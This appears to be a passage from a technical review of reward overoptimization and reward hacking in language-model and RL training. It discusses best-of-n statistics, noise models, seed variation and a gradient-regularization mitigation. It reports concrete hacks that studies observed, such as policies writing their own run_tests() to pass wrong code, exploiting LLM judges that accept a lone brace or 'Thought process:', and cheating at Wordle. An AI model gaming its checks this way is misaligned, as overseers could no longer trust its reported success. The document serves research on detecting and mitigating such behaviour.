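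Coverage of the responses is therefore not enough, and the timing of the labels also seems to matter. Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that part of DPO's loss acts like a KL penalty when the pairs come from the current policy. When the pairs come from an older policy, the same term can push probability towards responses outside the data, and this effect grows as the current policy moves away from that older policy. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiments fit this account, since light shuffling left performance unchanged and heavier shuffling made it much worse.

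## The 2026 re-measurement and the statistics behind the smooth curve

Choosing the highest of many random draws gives a smooth rise in reward even without a neural network, so ordinary statistics explains part of the overoptimization curve. The later fall needs a separate explanation because the simplest statistical models don't predict it. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues published new measurements and a short derivation of the rise.

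### Peak reward and the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts the height of the peak. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. A 70-billion-parameter gold model then labelled 300 pairs per prompt, 300,000 in total. In a noisy version, they drew each label at random, with probabilities that depended on the gap in gold reward, which reversed 34 per cent of the labels.

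They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each M, they ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n. They then fitted the line a + b√(log M) to these peaks.

They also tested exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each fitted line accounts for.

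| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

For the smallest reward model, plain log M fits about as well as √(log M). With best-of-n, its R² is 0.990 with clean labels and 0.954 with noisy ones. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range. At ten evenly spaced values of √(log M), a straight line in √(log M) accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variation in log M. Paired tests did favour the square root for the two larger reward models with clean labels.

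The measurements rule out much faster growth. For the smallest model with clean labels, R² falls to 0.80 for a fit in √M and 0.57 for a fit in M. Peak gold reward therefore grows very slowly with data, but the exact formula is uncertain.

These fits use only each curve's maximum, so they don't test whether the curves fall in the same way afterwards. If gold reward was still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded maximum is the last point.

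### Five training runs

Aouad and colleagues report no repeated training seeds. The table's ten fits come from only five training runs, because best-of-n and tilting use the same reward models.

The ten points behind each fit also appear to be checkpoints from a single run. Training made one pass through the data, with 600 comparisons per update, so M = 600 corresponds to one update and M = 300,000 to 500 updates. Each reward model was trained on about twice as many comparisons as the one before, so about half of its comparisons were also used to train the previous one.

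A high R² therefore shows that the peak rises steadily as one reward model is trained on more data. A new seed could move the whole line up or down without lowering R², since each fit has its own a and b. The five runs do follow the same general form across model sizes and label types, which, like the size trends in the 2022 study, is indirect evidence that chance doesn't dominate the results.

Aouad and colleagues suggest that R² is lower with noisy labels because averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. But they drew the noisy labels only once, so the extra scatter could come from that particular draw.

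### Where the square root comes from

The derivation starts with the entropy inequality. For any quantity f that depends on the response, and any policy π at a KL divergence of K from the starting policy π₀,

E_π[f] ≤ K + log E_π₀[exp(f)]

where E_π is the average over the policy's responses. To see why, make a third policy by multiplying each response's probability under π₀ by exp(f) and rescaling. The KL divergence of π from this third policy is the right-hand side minus the left, and a KL divergence can't be negative.

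Now suppose that the gold rewards R of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Set f = t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the log term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The first term is large when t is small, and the second is large when t is large. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at t = √(2K)/σ. Each term is then σ√(K/2), so

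gain ≤ σ√(2K) = √2 σd

No policy at distance d can gain more than this, however it was trained. This limit is linear in d, which helps explain why gold reward rises so regularly with d. If σ is 1, the coefficient α in the best-of-n formula can't exceed about 1.41.

Aouad and colleagues derive a second ceiling from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in their model the data provide no information about any other response. If a fraction p of responses are suitable for a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM responses, so its gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

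They show that a policy can come close to the lower of the two ceilings. In their construction, the comparisons cover every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which would fully rank 774 responses when M = 300,000. The policy then picks the best suitable response from the set. For large M and K, this achieves at least about 1/√2 of the ceiling.

The experiment tests this theory only loosely. The theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but all the test prompts in the experiment were new, so any gain came from generalization, which p represents only crudely. The theory also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions had a longer tail of bad responses. The good fit suggests that the slow growth doesn't depend on these assumptions, but it doesn't confirm the theory's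 account of how reward models learn.

### The best of many normal draws

Best-of-n with a perfect reward model comes close to the KL ceiling. The table compares the ceiling with the average value of the largest of n normal draws, both in units of σ.

| n | KL divergence | d | Ceiling | Average largest draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
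| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

The last column is always between 1.29 and 1.35 times d, so a graph of it against d would look almost straight. The same calculation applies outside language models. If men's heights followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 1,000 men would average 23 cm above the mean, and the tallest of 60,000 would average 30 cm above it.

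The ceiling applies to PPO too, but PPO policies stay much further below it because they need far more KL for the same gain. The table therefore explains the rise in best-of-n curves better than the rise in PPO curves.

### Adding noise to the score

Independent normal noise in the proxy reward slows the rise in gold reward without reversing it. If the gold reward has variance σ² and the noise has a mean of zero and variance τ², a response with proxy reward c has an average gold reward of

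μ + (c − μ) σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Gao and colleagues call the resulting shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. When the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, best-of-8,192 raises the proxy reward by 5.4σ and the gold reward by 2.7σ. This noise lowers α in the fitted formula but gives no reason for β to be above zero.

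A reward model could correct for this noise by shrinking its scores towards the mean. Ideally, each score would be the best estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy's expected gain in gold reward would then equal its expected gain in proxy reward. With harder optimization, the expected gold reward would plateau when the data run out, but never fall.

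They advise developers to keep the KL divergence near log(pM) to avoid overoptimization, but in their own model, further KL neither improves performance nor reduces it. If performance does fall, that suggests the reward model gives the responses that optimization selects higher scores than its training data justify.

### Noise that can bend the curve

Other kinds of independent noise can make gold reward fall. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed best-of-n with a bounded gold reward. With normal noise, the average gold reward climbs towards its maximum. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, it levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, as in Student's t-distribution, it eventually returns to its starting value.

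The difference depends on how a response is most likely to reach an extreme score. Very large errors are so rare under normal noise that the top-scoring response probably also has a high gold reward. Under heavy-tailed noise, a single very large error is enough to produce an extreme score, so the top score carries almost no information about quality.

Gui and colleagues confirmed this in simulations up to n = 512. When the noise was t-distributed with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, gold reward started to fall at all six levels of correlation between proxy and gold. With 30 degrees of freedom, gold reward was still rising at n = 512, although their theorem predicts that it will eventually fall.

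An earlier paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), proved related results for policies trained with a KL penalty, then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. The 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model's scores for 16,000 Llama responses looked roughly normal. A direct search for high-scoring text found only very improbable strings. Using the best of them in 1 per cent of answers would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

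This makes heavy-tailed noise a less likely cause of the falls in practice, though the tests measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues also note that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

Errors that depend on response quality can do more damage than independent noise. Such noise can't push best-of-n below its starting value, because it never makes a better response less likely to win than a worse one. But if the noise is largest for bad responses, the most extreme scores tend to belong to bad responses. Gui and colleagues show that even normal noise can then make best-of-n worse than random choice. In one simulation with a downturn, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of ordinary pairs correctly.

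### What β may measure

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves responses outside the range the reward model was trained on. They interpret the smooth decrease in β for larger reward models as a gradual improvement in robustness.

With PPO, the policy can learn to write responses that the starting policy would almost never produce. Best-of-n draws every response from the starting policy, so the problem there must be that the highest-scoring responses are rare. The 90,000 training comparisons in the 2022 study contained 180,000 responses. On average, only about three of those would be as extreme as the top one in 60,000, so the reward model had little evidence about such responses.

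This is a plausible reading of β, but the curve fits don't test it. Either larger errors on bad responses or heavy-tailed noise could produce the same fall without any unfamiliar text.

Experiments that change only the scoring give more direct evidence that the fall comes from the reward model's errors. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) sampled 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and built an artificial proxy for the true reward. The proxy matched the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, whose order it reversed. As n increased, true reward rose and then fell, even when only the top 5 per cent were reversed.

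Gui and colleagues produced a fall in the share of correct selections with a real reward model by withholding the question from it. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with Tulu, an open reward model. When they gave the model both the question and the answer, the share showed no statistically clear fall. When they gave it only the answer, the share peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256.

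When the researchers kept the usual format but masked the question, there was no clear fall, so missing information about the question wasn't the whole cause. Because the policy and its answers were the same throughout, the fall must have come from how the reward model handled an unfamiliar format.

### Other possible shapes

Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes the curve can take under methods such as best-of-n, so an imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce a hump. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) arrives at nearly the same list for tasks with right and wrong answers. Roughly, the shape depends on how gold reward changes with proxy reward in two parts of the ranking.

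| Shape as n increases | Among ordinary responses | Among top-scoring responses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Gold rises with proxy | Gold rises with proxy |
| Rise, then fall | Gold rises with proxy | Gold falls as proxy rises |
| Fall, then recovery | Gold falls as proxy rises | Gold rises with proxy |
| Steady decline | Gold falls as proxy rises | Gold falls as proxy rises |

Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, but this claim is too strong. Suppose the gold reward is 0 for the lower half of the proxy ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th percentile, and 1 above that. Average gold reward then turns twice, rising to 0.93 at n = 6, dropping below 0.06 by n = 500 and recovering to 0.99 by n = 50,000.

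Gui and colleagues prove the correct rule, which compares the best-of-n curve with a plot of average gold reward against the responses' proxy-reward rank. The curve can't have more turning points than the plot, but it can have fewer because best-of-n can smooth them away. The curve can therefore fall only if the plot falls somewhere.

The four shapes matter in practice because Khalaf and colleagues saw more than one of them with real reward models. Reusing the design of Coste and colleagues, they trained 44-million-parameter Pythia reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with clean labels or with a quarter of them flipped, and used four seeds per setting. Some reward models produced the usual rise and fall, others an immediate decline, and a few a late recovery, which the researchers call reward grokking. They don't count how many of the 32 runs produced each shape, so it is unclear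 how often a new seed alone would change the shape.

If gold reward immediately falls below its starting value, independent noise can't be the only error. The decline also means that the reward model scores the worse of two ordinary responses higher more often than not, which is odd for a model trained on mostly correct labels. The training pairs came from at most 1,000 prompts, compared with 46,000 for Coste and colleagues, so these reward models may have generalized badly to new prompts.

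Falls also seem uncommon in some settings. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in a public data set, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures among top-ranked responses, all in code generation.

### A generic rise and a particular fall

For best-of-n, almost any reward model would produce a smooth curve with a nearly straight early rise, provided its scores correlate with gold reward and its errors are well behaved. The early slope depends mainly on the strength of that correlation. If a new seed changes the correlation from 0.70 to 0.74, the slope rises by only about 6 per cent.

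Whether gold reward falls, and where, depends on the particular reward model and can be far more sensitive. Yano and colleagues give a formula for the case where right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

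where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those for wrong ones. This is only an approximate scale for the turn and not the exact peak. In an invented example, the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1.

| Spread of wrong answers, σ_w | Approximate turning scale, n* | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 268,000 | 11.5 nats |
| 1.25 | 3,000 | 7.0 nats |
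| 1.30 | 260 | 4.6 nats |

A 4 per cent change in the spread moves the turn by a factor of ten or more. Reward models that differ only in their seed could easily vary by that much and still have similar accuracy on ordinary pairs. In an experiment limited to 12,500 samples, as in Coste and colleagues' study, the first reward model in the table would show no fall, but the other two would. This is one possible explanation for why only some of their five seeds produced a downturn.

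Agreement between the early parts of two curves is therefore weak evidence that the later parts will agree. In the 2022 study, β also changes smoothly with reward-model size, which is more informative because it doesn't follow from the statistics of choosing the largest draw.

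## Experiments that test for sudden or seed-dependent reward hacking

The curves described so far change gradually, but some agents change abruptly when they find one high-reward exploit. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. The flaw can be in a hand-written formula, an automatic test, or a learned reward model. In recent experiments, repeated runs often find the same exploit, but they can find it at quite different times, and some never do.

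### Sharp drops as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on the true reward. The agents were not language models, and the proxies were fixed formulas.

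The researchers varied the agent's capability mainly by changing its network's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Fell sharply |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Fell sharply |
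| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Fell sharply |
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Did not fall |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Fell sharply |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | Did not fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Fell without a sharp drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | Did not fall |

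Pan and colleagues call the four sharp drops phase transitions. Past a critical size, the proxy reward jumps, the true reward drops and the agent's behavior changes qualitatively.

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp, so the traffic on the highway never has to slow down.

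In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars average 9 metres per second and take 100 seconds to cover 900 metres. If it stops, the other 20 average 10 metres per second, which raises the average speed of all 21 cars to 9.5. Those 20 cars take 90 seconds, but if the stopped car takes 1,000, the average commute rises to 133 seconds. Few behaviours lie between merging and stopping, so a gradual gain in capability can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

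For this task, Pan and colleagues published 23 policies of various sizes and labelled 7 of them problematic. They left out policies that were hard to classify, so the two groups look more distinct than they would in a complete set. The task is also an extreme case, the only one they tested in which proxy and true reward were negatively correlated.

Pan and colleagues don't state how many training seeds they used for each point on their graphs. For the traffic policies, they averaged the true reward over five simulations, which reduces only measurement error. If they trained only one policy of each size, part of a sharp drop could be luck. At intermediate sizes, policies from some seeds might merge and others might stop.

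Agents trained on the same proxy can differ in whether they hack it. In the Riverraid task that rewarded survival without shooting, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, while others learned to fly well. Pan and colleagues don't say whether size or seed caused the difference.

They also found the more familiar curve when they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement: true reward rose at first and then fell. With the same proxy, true reward had not fallen as network size increased, so whether a decline appears can depend on how researchers increase optimization.

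### How much reinforcement learning varies between seeds

Reinforcement learning on control tasks is known for large differences between seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 possible splits, so an unlucky one could exaggerate the difference. Still, if the two groups had been labeled as different algorithms, a researcher could easily have reported that one was better.

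The size of the effect depends on the task. With PPO, the average score on HalfCheetah was 3,043 (95 per cent confidence interval 1,920 to 4,165). On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average was 2,715, with a much narrower interval of 2,589 to 2,847.

Few studies run enough seeds to measure this variation well. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the results varied. Studies typically used 3 to 10 runs, but median scores across the games needed about 50 to 100 to be reliable. Using medians, the researchers needed 100 runs to reliably detect an artificial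 10 per cent increase in one algorithm's scores.

A small number of runs can also miss an exploit. If one run in five hacks the reward, a set of three runs will show no hacking 51 per cent of the time, a set of five 33 per cent and a set of ten 11 per cent.

### Why a shared starting model could reduce variation

Coste and colleagues found little variation between policy seeds under PPO, which seems to conflict with these results. This may be because their policies all started from the same fine-tuned language model. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, each seed started with a different random network that had not yet learned to move. Early luck then affects what an agent tries next, and so what it learns from. Fine-tuning runs that share a starting model begin with the same distribution over responses, and most of the responses they sample are already sensible.

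Theory partly supports this idea. With a KL penalty, the starting policy and the reward determine a single optimal policy, whatever the seed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that this policy keeps the original odds between any two responses with the same reward. If a model initially gives the right answer four times as often as a wrong answer that the checker also accepts, the optimal policy does too. Every run that reached this optimum would therefore hack at the same rate. But in practice, training often uses little or no penalty, and each update changes weights that all prompts share.

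Li and colleagues studied a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. In one condition, the checker accepted one wrong answer, the same for all 64 problems. The hack fraction, which is the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over problems, began at about 0.13. After training, it was between 0.02 and 0.08 in five of the ten seeds, between 0.14 and 0.22 in four, and 0.56 in one.

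Half the runs ended with less hacking than the typical starting model, and half ended with more. The researchers computed each update from the exact probabilities of all 100 possible answers, so luck in sampling answers can't explain the spread. It more likely comes from differences between the starting networks, which they trained from scratch. At three times the learning rate, all ten seeds ended with more hacking than they began with, so training settings can outweigh these differences.

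Runs that start from the same model can also differ by chance in when they find a rare exploit. Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per training step. If 1 in 100 responses contains the exploit, nearly every run will produce it within two or three steps. If only 1 in 100,000 does, the average wait is about 390 steps, but one run in ten will find it within 41 steps and another one in ten will still not have found it after 900. Runs from the same model should therefore be most consistent for exploits the model already produces.

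Fine-tuned language models still vary from run to run. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak in a group conversation and compared two reward objectives. The objectives scored 0.520 and 0.549, a difference no larger than that between repeated runs of one objective. None of these studies compares fine-tuning with training from scratch on the same task, so the effect of a shared starting point remains a plausible but untested explanation.

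### The share of runs that hack

Most recent experiments on reward hacking use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training led to hacking of the checker with all five seeds. The share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. However, 56 per cent of the accepted answers were already hacks before reinforcement learning began, so no run had to discover how to hack the checker.

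In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". Without a penalty for cheating, 82 to 91 per cent of the solutions that passed the tests were cheats, depending on the training setting. These averages don't show how much individual seeds differed.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The starting model wrote such things only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added 14 of these patterns to its fine-tuning data. An exploit then took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Three control runs without the added patterns showed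 no exploitation.

Problem difficulty matters because GRPO grades responses relative to each other. In a group of eight, a response receives an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if it is one of six. On hard problems, a successful exploit is often the only accepted response in its group, so it receives a large advantage.

Each seed also changed how often the patterns appeared in the fine-tuning data, so these 21 runs aren't pure repeats, and some of the variation that looks like chance came from the design. For example, one judge was exploited with only one of three seeds, the one where a pattern it tended to accept was common enough.

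EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems led to hacking less readily than the team had expected. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next.

A run without hacking can also be hard to interpret. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) trained agents in a small grid world where they can cheat by blocking a camera. Most settings were run with only one seed. The best run with a learned overseer never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It may have trained too little to discover the exploit, and one seed isn't enough to tell how often others would find it.

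### When hacking begins

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems and recorded the policy's behaviour at every step. In the main environment, the prompt states that a function called run_tests() will check the solution but doesn't show the function. The policy can therefore earn full reward by writing its own run_tests() that passes wrong code. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the responses hack.

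One study trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with eight recipes, using ten seeds for each. It repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset of reward hacking to predict the other's. The prediction was off by 23.5 per cent on average, and by 44.5 per cent for the recipe that put the most hackable problems last. Some of this error arises because the second group's median is itself uncertain.

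The ten runs of a recipe used the same problems in the same order, so the differences between them probably came mostly from the responses that each policy happened to sample. In one recipe, with a lower learning rate, the error was exactly zero, probably because hardly any of its runs reached the onset. Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset for runs that never reached it.

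Single runs are hard to predict, but the typical onset is easier. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how often a policy hacks on each problem and how reinforcing a hack on one problem spreads hacking to others. They fitted it to ten runs of a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its predictions of the median onset for the larger model were off by 11.3 per cent on average, less than half the error of five real runs.

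Lyu and colleagues found another regularity in the timing. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it should produce per training step at the start of training:

exposure = responses per step × share that contain the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

For instance, a pattern that appears in 4 per cent of 256 responses and passes 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of 6.1. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. At or above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began. Each pattern that took hold had already appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses.

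Deng and colleagues caution that the initial rate of hacking doesn't determine onset by itself. In their runs, a policy that hacked more often at first could take longer to reach the halfway point. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem also affected onset. Lyu and colleagues kept most of these settings fixed, so their rule may not hold under different ones.

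### Whether runs find the same exploit

Exposure also predicted which exploit came first. In all 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure came first. The pattern that the judge accepted at the highest rate came first in only 6 of them. A pattern that passes 90 per cent of the time but appears in 1 per cent of responses has an exposure of 2.3, so it would usually come after the one in the example above.

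The closest thing to a repeat is a set of six further runs, in which the researchers added only two patterns to the fine-tuning data. They tested three pairs of patterns, with two seeds per pair. For each pair, both runs exploited the same pattern first, even though each run appears to have started from its own fine-tuned model.

The runs didn't always end with the exploit they started with. In three of them, the other pattern took over between 10 and 130 steps later. Once nearly every response contains the first exploit, that exploit no longer scores above its group's average, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. For one of the pairs, the runs with both seeds started with the same exploit but ended with different ones, because one policy had stopped producing the rival pattern and so didn't switch to it.

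Policies also tend to converge on one exploit when the environment favours it. In another of Deng and colleagues' environments, policies could pass by satisfying only the example tests in the prompt. At first, most responses that did so were ordinary wrong solutions, and far fewer blatantly hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding came to dominate.

### How steps average into a slope

Suppose five runs find an exploit at steps 110, 170, 210, 260 and 330, and each run's gold reward is 1.0 before that step and 0.2 after it.

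| Training step | Runs that have found the exploit | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 250 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 350 | 5 | 0.20 |

The average declines steadily over 250 steps, but no run ever has a gold reward between 0.2 and 1.0. If F(t) is the share of runs that have found the exploit by step t, the average is

1.0 − 0.8 F(t)

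The slope of the average therefore depends on how widely the discovery times are spread, not on how fast any one policy changes. If all five runs had found the exploit within ten steps of each other, the average would have dropped sharply. Averaging over seeds at each network size could smooth out a phase transition in the same way.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any training. Each language model played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with a memory that carried over between games in a series, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. The first hack came at different games in different series, and a model that had hacked once was much more likely to do so again. The share of series with at least one hack therefore rises over several games, even though each series goes from no hacks to its first in a single game.

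Plotting every run separately would show the steps. Researchers can also align the runs at the moment each one found the exploit, then average them. In the example above, that would turn the slope back into a single drop from 1.0 to 0.2. A standard deviation band gives a weaker hint, since it would be widest in the middle of the decline, when some runs have switched and others haven't.

A smooth curve from a single run rules out the policy switching to an exploit on all prompts at once. But the policy might adopt the exploit on a few more prompts at each step, so that its average gold reward falls gradually while its answer to any one prompt changes abruptly. To check for this, researchers have to track the same prompts across checkpoints, as Deng and colleagues did with their coding problems.

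## A 2026 study of reward hacking and sharp optima

If exploiting policies occupy only a small part of the reachable parameter space, a slight random change to the parameters of one might remove much of its reward. Such a policy is at a sharp maximum, where expected reward drops steeply as the parameters change. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness and reward-model accuracy during the same training run. They argue that hacked policies are often at sharp maxima, so training that avoids such maxima should reduce hacking. This training reduced hacking in most of their experiments, but they offer less direct evidence that the hacked policies were at sharp maxima.

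### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues want a policy with a high proxy reward that also stays where the reward model is accurate. Ideally, they would maximize

E[r(x, y)] − γ × (reward-model loss on the policy's own responses)

where γ sets the weight of the second term. Computing that loss would take new preference labels every time the policy changed, so they replace it with a quantity they can calculate during training:

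E[r(x, y)] − γ ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the expected proxy reward, and its gradient ∇J is how fast J changes with each of the policy's parameters. The gradient norm, ‖∇J‖, is large where small changes in the parameters change J a lot. Gradient regularization penalizes this norm.

The gradient is zero at the exact top of any smooth peak, whether narrow or broad. The penalty affects the two kinds of peak differently only because training takes noisy steps around the top. In an invented one-dimensional example, two peaks have the same height but curvatures of 1 and 10. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the squared gradient is 0.01 on the broad peak and 1 on the narrow one, so the penalty is 100 times as large on the narrow peak.

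To apply the penalty, the researchers compute the gradient at the current parameters. They then shift the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers reward fastest, compute the gradient again on the same responses, and use the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update. With the settings for their mathematics experiments, their pseudocode reduces to using the second gradient alone. This is close to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older method that also takes its gradient at a slightly worse nearby point.

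### From flat maxima to accurate scores

The theoretical argument has three steps. The first, that a gradient penalty steers training towards flat maxima, comes from earlier work on supervised learning.

The second step connects the policy's parameters to its responses. Call two responses a sharp pair if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Ackermann and colleagues prove that a policy at a sufficiently flat maximum rarely produces sharp pairs. Changing the parameters shifts the policy's average response, and if no small shift lowers the reward much, the proxy reward must be nearly level around that average. A sharp pair must then include at least one response far from the average. The formal bound is

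P(sharp pair) ≤ 2 P(‖Z‖ > ρ)

where Z is a response's random deviation from the average and ρ is the radius within which no sharp pair can occur. For a given size of parameter change, ρ increases as the drop in reward gets smaller.

In the third step, sharp pairs imply reward-model error. Suppose the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it differs by at most Lδ between responses within a distance δ, for some constant L. If K is greater than Lδ, then

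excess loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P(sharp pair)

The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than the true reward would. For example, if K is 2 and Lδ is 0.1, the reward model gives the response it scores higher in a sharp pair at least an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, but the true chance is at most 52 per cent. If a tenth of the policy's pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

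These results don't show that the proxy reward is accurate at a flat maximum. Sharp pairs guarantee some error, but a reward model can be wrong without producing sharp pairs. For example, a preference for length, like the one that probably caused the longer summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, could raise the score gradually with each added word, and a policy could still exploit it.

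Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that gradient regularization could even cause hacking if the proxy reward had a flat but incorrect maximum, although they didn't observe this. They titled the first version of the paper, from February 2026, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but changed "Prevents" to "Mitigates" for the conference version.

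The proofs also assume that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy draws them from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually. Language models, however, write discrete words, and there is no obvious distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a model's internal representations, where texts with similar meanings should be close together. They concede that mathematics problems may still violate the Lipschitz assumption, because a correct solution and one with a single wrong digit could be close together but have very different true rewards.

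### Sharpness measured during training

The direct measurements of sharpness come from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained on TL;DR. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the preference data. At each checkpoint, the researchers tried 32 small random perturbations of the policy's parameters and recorded the largest drop in expected proxy reward. They also sampled new pairs of summaries from the policy, labelled them with the gold model and calculated the reward model's loss on them.

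This run used reference resets, in which the KL penalty measures distance from a recent copy of the policy instead of the starting policy. The researchers normally updated the copy every 200 steps. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the reward model's loss all fell.

The theory predicts this, but all three quantities follow the reset cycle, so they could move together without affecting one another. The run was also successful, so it shows that sharpness changed as a policy improved but doesn't show that exploiting policies are sharper than others. 32 random perturbations test very few directions in a billion-dimensional space, so a peak that is narrow in only a few directions could look flat.

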